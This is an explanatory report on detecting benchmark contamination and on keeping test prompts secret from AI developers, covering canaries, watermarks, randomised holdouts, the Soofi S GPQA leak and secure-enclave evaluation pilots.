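Limited access is another obstacle, because many membership tests need the probability that the model gave to each word fragment, and some APIs don't return it. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a test that uses only the model's text and rivals several methods that need full access. But the tester has to write the beginning of the model's answer, and some providers no longer allow this on newer models. According to the paper, such outside evidence also can't by itself prove that a developer trained on particular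 data.

*CleanScore* describes a test with a firmer guarantee, based on question order. A model that trained on a benchmark's published file assigns a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. The test is poorly suited to stored prompts because an evaluator usually sends each question as a separate request. A developer would probably shuffle those requests before training, so the model would have no order to learn.

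An evaluator without access to a model's probabilities can compare its accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions. *CleanScore* measured how much this comparison misses by deliberately leaking questions to four models. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The comparison detects only the difference of about 6 points, so it misses roughly three-quarters of the gain. The paper's formal rule for declaring contamination was even less sensitive, catching a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 percent of audits.

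### Marking the questions in advance

Evaluators can make leaks easier to recognise by marking the questions before sending them. The simplest mark is a canary string, a run of characters that would not occur elsewhere. The public benchmark BIG-Bench includes one so that developers can find its files and leave them out of training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this works only if developers act on the marker, so it fails if a developer wants the leak. According to the tianpan.co blog post *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed*, the base version of GPT-4 had memorised several BIG-Bench tasks despite the string.

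Unlike a public canary, a private one could show which copy of a test a developer trained on. An evaluator could put a different random string in the prompts it sends to each developer. If a later Gemini model produced the string sent only to Google, the leak must have come from those prompts or from the evaluator's own records. The chance of producing 12 random digits by luck is one in a trillion. However, a model may not memorise a string that appears only a few times in its training data, and a developer can easily find and remove a string that appears in every prompt.

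Invented details are harder to spot. Suppose eight of the nonprofit's programming tasks each mention a fictional software library, and a computer chose each name at random from its own list of ten. The nonprofit later shows a new model each list and asks which name belongs to the task. A model that never saw the tasks can only guess, whatever names it prefers, because the choices were random. The probability that it gets at least five of the eight right is

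56 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9³ + 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,300. The nonprofit needs only the model's text answers to run this test. It would catch training on the items, but a developer that reworded the tasks might drop the names.

A watermark is spread throughout a question's wording. A language model rewrites each question while software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and nudges the model towards green ones. A model that trains on the rewritten questions should pick up a slight preference for green words in the same places. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tested this with models of a billion weights. On ARC-Easy, a science test, models scored about the same on the rewritten questions as on the originals, even when 80 percent of the word fragments were green. The detection test gives the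 probability that a model that had not trained on the questions would show as strong a preference, so the evaluator can choose the false-alarm rate. Code and formulas are harder to watermark than prose because they can be reworded less freely.

The marking method closest to the problem of stored prompts comes from three Google researchers. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) studied whether a customer could tell that a provider had used documents from logged sessions in reinforcement learning. The customer uploads documents containing a rare trigger, asks for answers in an odd style, such as with a certain string of emojis, and rates those answers highly. If the provider trains on the sessions, the new model should become slightly more likely to use that style when the trigger appears.

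The experiment used 100 models for each of two tasks, half trained with the documents and half without. When marked sessions made up 1 percent of the training data, the better result was a detection rate of 67 percent (uncertainty interval 33 to 77 percent) at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is too high for an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 developers broke the rule, the test would flag about 34 of them and 95 innocent ones, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right. It is also hard for the evaluator's sessions to make up 1 percent of the training set. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 sessions, based on published training sets of 31,000 and 144,000 examples, but it would take 10,000 in a set of a million. The method also relies on ratings, and submitting one in a consumer app can give the developer permission to do the training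 that the evaluator wanted to test for.

### What open training data proved about GPQA

An outsider who can read the training data can look for test questions directly, without these inferences. In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch found reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, in the published training data of Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem and apologised in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

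The developers had meant one of their datasets to contain rewordings of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default, and the developers' software selected files by that label, so it included the GPQA file. The same mistake brought in three other benchmarks, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

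The developers tracked the model's scores during training and saw nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, with no jump when training reached the contaminated data. That 11.1-point gain was between the gains on two other benchmarks, which were 9.0 and 18.3 points. An outside evaluator, who sees only the scores of finished models, would have had even less chance of noticing the contamination.

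Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated every model's averages without them and released a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each source against a list based on the original publications. They also search the final training data for strings of words that match their tests, but this does little to catch reworded questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

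The open data showed that the questions were there and how they had got in, but not how much of the 11-point rise they caused. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the later training without them. That stage used about a quarter of the training text, and the whole run took 253,000 GPU-hours, so a repeat would take roughly 60,000 GPU-hours.

A company that trained on customers' prompts could hardly publish its data for inspection, because it would be publishing the customers' text too.

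### Sending a random half

Evaluators can test for the effect of storage without seeing any training data if they control which questions the developer receives. Suppose the nonprofit writes 400 new tasks and has a computer pick 200 at random. It sends those 200 through an ordinary API account whose terms allow 30 days' storage, and keeps the other 200 private. A year later it runs all 400 on the developer's newest model. Because the split was random, the only systematic difference between the halves is that the developer received one of them earlier.

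For *n* tasks in each half and a true accuracy of *p*, the smallest difference the nonprofit would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at 5 percent significance, is about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance of detection. At 60 percent accuracy and $600 a task:

| Tasks per half | Detectable difference | Cost of writing the tasks |
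|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.7 points | $240,000 |
| 500 | 8.7 points | $600,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | $1.2 million |
| 4,000 | 3.1 points | $4.8 million |

An evaluator would need about 500 tasks in each half to detect the 8.75-point gain from the earlier example, in which a model had learned a quarter of the tasks. Almost no evaluator could afford a test large enough to detect a gain of two or three points from an accidental leak.

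The nonprofit can detect a smaller difference with the same number of tasks if it writes them in pairs matched on topic and difficulty, then tosses a coin to decide which of each pair to send. If results within pairs have a correlation of 0.3, the detectable difference with 200 tasks per half falls from 13.7 to 11.5 points. The nonprofit can also use older models' results to adjust for task difficulty. If those results explain 40 percent of the variation in the new model's results, the adjustment lowers the detectable difference from 13.7 to 10.6 points. The nonprofit can get these results by running open-weight models on its own machines. As in any comparison of seen and unseen tests, it should not run the unsent half on the developer's older models until the new one is out.

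A gap between the halves would show that sending the tasks mattered, but not that storage was the cause. To test that, the nonprofit needs to send a third random group through an account with zero data retention. If storage is the cause and the developer honours the agreement, only the group sent through the ordinary account should gain. If the zero-retention group also gained, the developer had probably kept text it had promised not to keep.

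Sending a different random half of the tasks to each of several developers would help rule out other routes by which the tasks could have leaked. If the nonprofit's file had leaked, every task would be exposed, and no developer's model should do especially well on the half that its developer had received. *LeakScale* (2026) uses a similar design in the laboratory. Its questions have four plausible choices, and only a private fact determines which is correct. The researchers gave the facts for half of the questions to one adapter, a small set of extra weights for a model, and the facts for the other half to a second adapter, so that each adapter served as the comparison for the other.

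Comparing random halves of a test doesn't reveal training on its format. If someone at the company reads the 200 stored tasks and orders thousands of similar ones, the next model will improve on both halves, so the difference between them won't show the gain. The gain can also spread to both halves when a developer trains on the exact questions. *CleanScore* trained two small models on a random half of 120 arithmetic questions and measured how much better each model did on the original wording than on rewordings. This advantage spread across the whole set, so it was 1.8 points larger for the exposed half in one model and 0.5 points smaller in the other.

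To catch imitation, the nonprofit could randomise kinds of task instead of single tasks. It might invent 40 kinds unlike anything it has published, write ten tasks of each, and send all the tasks from 20 kinds chosen at random. A developer that imitated the tasks it saw would improve mainly on those 20 kinds. But a model tends to pass or fail tasks of the same kind together. If results within a kind have a correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable difference rises from 13.7 to about 19 points.

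The nonprofit should also use an account that doesn't identify it as an evaluator, since a developer that recognised the test could choose not to use those prompts. Before sending anything, it should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the split so that it can later show it didn't rearrange the halves.

Nobody appears to have published the results of such an experiment on a commercial API. Epoch AI's FrontierMath holdout is the closest example. However, it is too small, and OpenAI didn't get the other problems from a log.

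### Records inside the company

Outsiders can detect one kind of storage by themselves. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 API providers by sending repeated prompts and timing the responses, because a provider responds faster if it has saved its earlier work on the same text. A fast response shows that some trace of the prompt is still on the provider's servers. It reveals nothing about the abuse log or training, so for those an auditor needs the company's own records:

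| Suspected use of the stored questions | Records that could show it |
|---|---|
| Training on the items, deliberately or by accident | The training data and the list of datasets in each run |
| Writing similar tasks | The log of who opened the prompts, and the instructions to task writers |
| Choosing between versions | Results of internal tests, with the questions in them |
| Studying failures | The access log, and plans for the next round of training |

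An access log alone can prove very little, since an entry may only record a legitimate safety review and automated copying may leave no entry. The log is much more useful alongside the training data, because an auditor could then trace a question from the log to a dataset and then to a training run.

If the evaluator had marked its questions with a random string, software could easily search the training data for it, even in a very large dataset. Reworded questions would take longer to find, because the auditor has to search by meaning and check the closest matches by hand. The search wouldn't expose the questions any further, since the developer has already received them. But it could miss questions if the developer's list of its training data is incomplete, so the auditor should compare that list with the records the training software made automatically.

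Few outsiders can run any of these tests. Some customers can see access logs, but the standard API terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give them a right to search training data or internal test results.

Parties to a lawsuit can get more access to a developer's training data. The New York Times and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data for their articles on machines OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the lawyers said the original folder structure and file names were lost, so the publishers could no longer use the recovered data to determine where OpenAI had used their articles. OpenAI disputed this account. An auditor tracing a benchmark question would need the same kind of information and should keep an independent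 copy of the results.

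## Testing a model without showing its developer the questions

If a developer never receives the test questions, nobody has to search its training data for them. Testing a closed model this way requires running it where the developer can't copy the questions and their owner can't copy the weights.

The simplest place to run such a test is on a trusted third party's computer. In the face-recognition tests that Truong and colleagues describe, companies submit their software to NIST, which runs it on secret images and often keeps them secret after the test. But few AI developers would give their model's weights to an outside laboratory, where one break-in could expose both the model and the test.

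### The 2024 proposal and its costs

Rajore and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the trust this requires, and built both into TRUCE, an open-source testing platform. The first uses secure hardware, meaning processors that encrypt their working memory so even the machine's owner can't read it. The second, secure multi-party computation, is a cryptographic method in which the developer and the evaluator keep their data on their own machines and exchange scrambled numbers until they have computed the result.

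They timed both methods on several open models. These are the figures for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model, on a test of 5,153 short passages:

| Where the test runs | Time per question | Whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's ordinary machine | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Two machines, with cryptography | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

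Secure hardware added about 1 percent to the running time. Cryptography made the test about 230 times slower and required sending 39 GB of data for every question. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is fair for a test with very short answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per answer, and the two machines would have to exchange more data for each token.

The cryptographic method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which commercial developers usually keep secret. Its fastest versions assume that both sides follow the protocol. Secure hardware can hide the architecture as well as the weights, but the evaluator has to trust the company that made the chip.

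### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first test of a proprietary model against a closed benchmark on secure hardware. The partners included AVERI (an institute that studies how to audit AI companies), OpenMined (a nonprofit that writes privacy software) and MLCommons (which builds benchmarks). OpenMined had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that this trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2 and the test was five rows of a biology dataset.

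AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. They were written to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

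Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from everything else. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, which should reveal any substituted software.
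3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its prompts and any code of its own. Everything travels encrypted, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and releases the results to whichever party the two sides chose in advance.
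6. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

The fourth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party black out the sensitive passages. A program then checks that the hidden code uses only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network, so the evaluator can approve code it hasn't fully read.

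In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and answers, and its staff graded the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's report, adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method could work, but not how Gemini behaved or whether its results differed from those of an ordinary API test.

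The partners called the test "double-blind", which is slightly misleading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the drug. Here, AVERI knew which model it was testing, and Google knew who was testing it. "Mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues also use, describes the arrangement better.

### What AVERI still had to trust

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report they published with their partners supports only a weaker claim.

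Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary components, and replacing them all with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect some of the code that ran beside its prompts, and the program couldn't check that code against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted both limits. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source to confirm that the fingerprint matched, although Google had published the source and the expected values. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

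An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Running the test on another company's cloud would have separated those roles.

Even so, the pilot protected the prompts much better than an API would have. Google would have had to plan a way around the enclave to read them, whereas an API routinely sends prompts to Google's servers. The prompts also never entered Google's ordinary logs, so software that assembles training data couldn't have collected them from there by mistake.

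The enclave doesn't prove that the weights inside it are from the model the developer sells. A developer could submit a more cautious version for a safety test, and the evaluator couldn't inspect the weights to check. The evaluator could send the same public prompts to the enclave and the ordinary API and compare the answers, though small differences in settings might make the comparison hard to interpret.

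The developer also has to trust that the questions are good. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check a random sample. If fewer than 95 percent of the questions were sound, the probability that 100 random ones would all pass is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006. Before the auditor chooses the sample, the benchmark's owner sends a cryptographic commitment to every question, which fixes the questions without revealing them. The enclave can later confirm that it is using the same ones. A sample of 100 would reveal less than 1 percent of the 24,000 prompts in AILuminate's first version, but most of the test for a nonprofit with 120 tasks.

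### What it cost, and where it would help most

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent, a figure they take from NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. They say the main obstacle was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, but they don't report how many hours this took. A small evaluator might struggle to get a developer's lawyers and engineers to do this work for one benchmark. The work per test should fall if developers reuse contracts and approved code.

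Model size is another limit. The pilot fitted on one NVIDIA chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, and the enclave would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. Testing agents would be harder still, because an agent that searches the web needs the outside connections that an enclave is designed to block. An evaluator could place a simulated website or a puzzle game inside the enclave instead.

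Secure hardware might be most valuable for held-out questions, because an evaluator could reuse them on one model after another without revealing them to the developers. Epoch AI could test models on its 50 held-out FrontierMath problems this way, and ARC Prize could do the same with its fully private games. Neither would need the developer to run every customer's requests in an enclave.

Some companies have begun to offer enclaves for ordinary requests too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. The paper also cites a technical approach from Anthropic that would keep prompts private. If such services covered the leading models, an evaluator could avoid much of the negotiation that the pilot involved.

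### First encounters, fresh questions and rotation

An evaluator without an enclave can let the developer see its questions but count only the first result. A model that the developer finished before receiving the questions can't have benefited from them, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust any promise about storage. Scale AI does something similar by barring models that may have seen its prompts.

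The rule has to apply to each developer rather than each model, because a new model may have learned from questions sent to an older one. A private test before release also has to count as the first encounter. Otherwise a developer could test an early version, study the questions in its log and then submit a better version.

The main cost of the rule is writing new questions. One developer's log shouldn't help its rivals, so an evaluator can use the same set once with each developer. But if each developer releases five models a year, the nonprofit from the earlier examples needs five sets of 120 tasks, which cost $360,000 (5 × $72,000). An evaluator that can't afford this has to leave some models untested. The sets may also differ in difficulty, which the nonprofit could measure by running open-weight models on each set.

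Software can produce new questions much more cheaply. Truong and colleagues describe tests that fill in templates with random values and calculate the answers at the same time, so each model gets questions nobody has seen. The question about the draining tank is easy to turn into a template. If the tank holds *V* litres, drains at *d* litres a minute and fills at *f* litres a minute, it empties in *V* / (*d* − *f*) minutes. With 100 possible volumes and whole-number rates from 1 to 20, there are 19,000 versions in which the tank empties.

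If each version of a test is generated from templates, a developer that memorised one version would gain almost nothing on the next. But anyone who read a few of the questions in a log could recognise the template and generate practice questions from it, so the developer could still train on the format. Varying the structure of the problem as well as the numbers would help. Templates suit arithmetic and logic puzzles much better than research mathematics or virology, where an expert has to think of each question.

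Truong and colleagues also cite an argument from economics for unpredictable tests. In models of how people change their behaviour to satisfy a scoring rule, some randomness in the rule can reduce wasteful gaming. But the same AI model may then score differently on two attempts, so small differences between models' scores mean less.

Evaluators can also replace their questions on a schedule. ARC Prize does this every year, which limits how long a leak is useful. But models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect scores in about seven months. A developer that obtained the benchmark's games in the first month could have used them for nearly the whole period in which the benchmark could distinguish between leading models.

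MLCommons keeps reserve prompts for AILuminate so it can switch to them whenever it suspects a leak. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) predicts that the benchmark will become less informative over time even with rotation. The reserve prompts could also serve as a holdout if the same people wrote both sets of prompts to the same instructions.

### Watching for misuse without reading the prompts

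Secrecy that hides an evaluator's prompts from a developer would also hide an attacker's. Many of AVERI's prompts asked for dangerous help, and only AVERI could read the answers. The risk was small because Google knew who AVERI was and had approved the code in advance. If a developer gave the same secrecy to any paying customer, it would miss attacks that show up only across many requests. Anthropic stores prompts mainly to detect such attacks.

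Failing to detect an attempt to build a biological weapon could lead to deaths, whereas a leaked benchmark costs its owner some money and makes one score less reliable. If developers had to choose one rule for every customer, storing customer data briefly with strict limits on access would be easier to defend than not monitoring for misuse.

Developers can give evaluators different data-retention terms, because software can look for patterns without showing anyone the text. The software could run inside an enclave, store a customer's recent requests there and send out only alerts, each with a category and a severity. With 10 categories and 4 levels of severity, each alert carries at most log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 bits, so 300 alerts carry at most about 1,600 bits, or roughly 200 characters of text. The developer could learn from the alerts that a test is mostly about virology, but couldn't reconstruct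 its questions.

If the developer sees only alerts, it can't tell whether they come from a virology test or a real attack. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing, the customer's staff can read the flagged text and investigate. This works well when an outsider has stolen a bank's login, but badly if the customer is the attacker, because the developer would be relying on the customer's own explanation.

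An evaluator could tell the developer when it will run a test and roughly how many alerts to expect, but it would then lose the protection of an anonymous account. An independent reviewer approved by both sides would avoid this problem. If an alert looked serious, the evaluator would show the flagged prompts to the reviewer, who would tell the developer only whether the requests belonged to a genuine test.

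An evaluator that already accepts zero data retention should also accept having the monitoring data kept in its own cloud account, provided that it holds the keys and no one at the developer can read the text. In both cases, the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep no other copy on its servers. ARC Prize could therefore accept such a service without undermining the purpose of its rule, though it might have to change the wording. An evaluator that doesn't trust a promise of zero retention gains little from keeping the monitoring data in its own account and would need an enclave or new questions.
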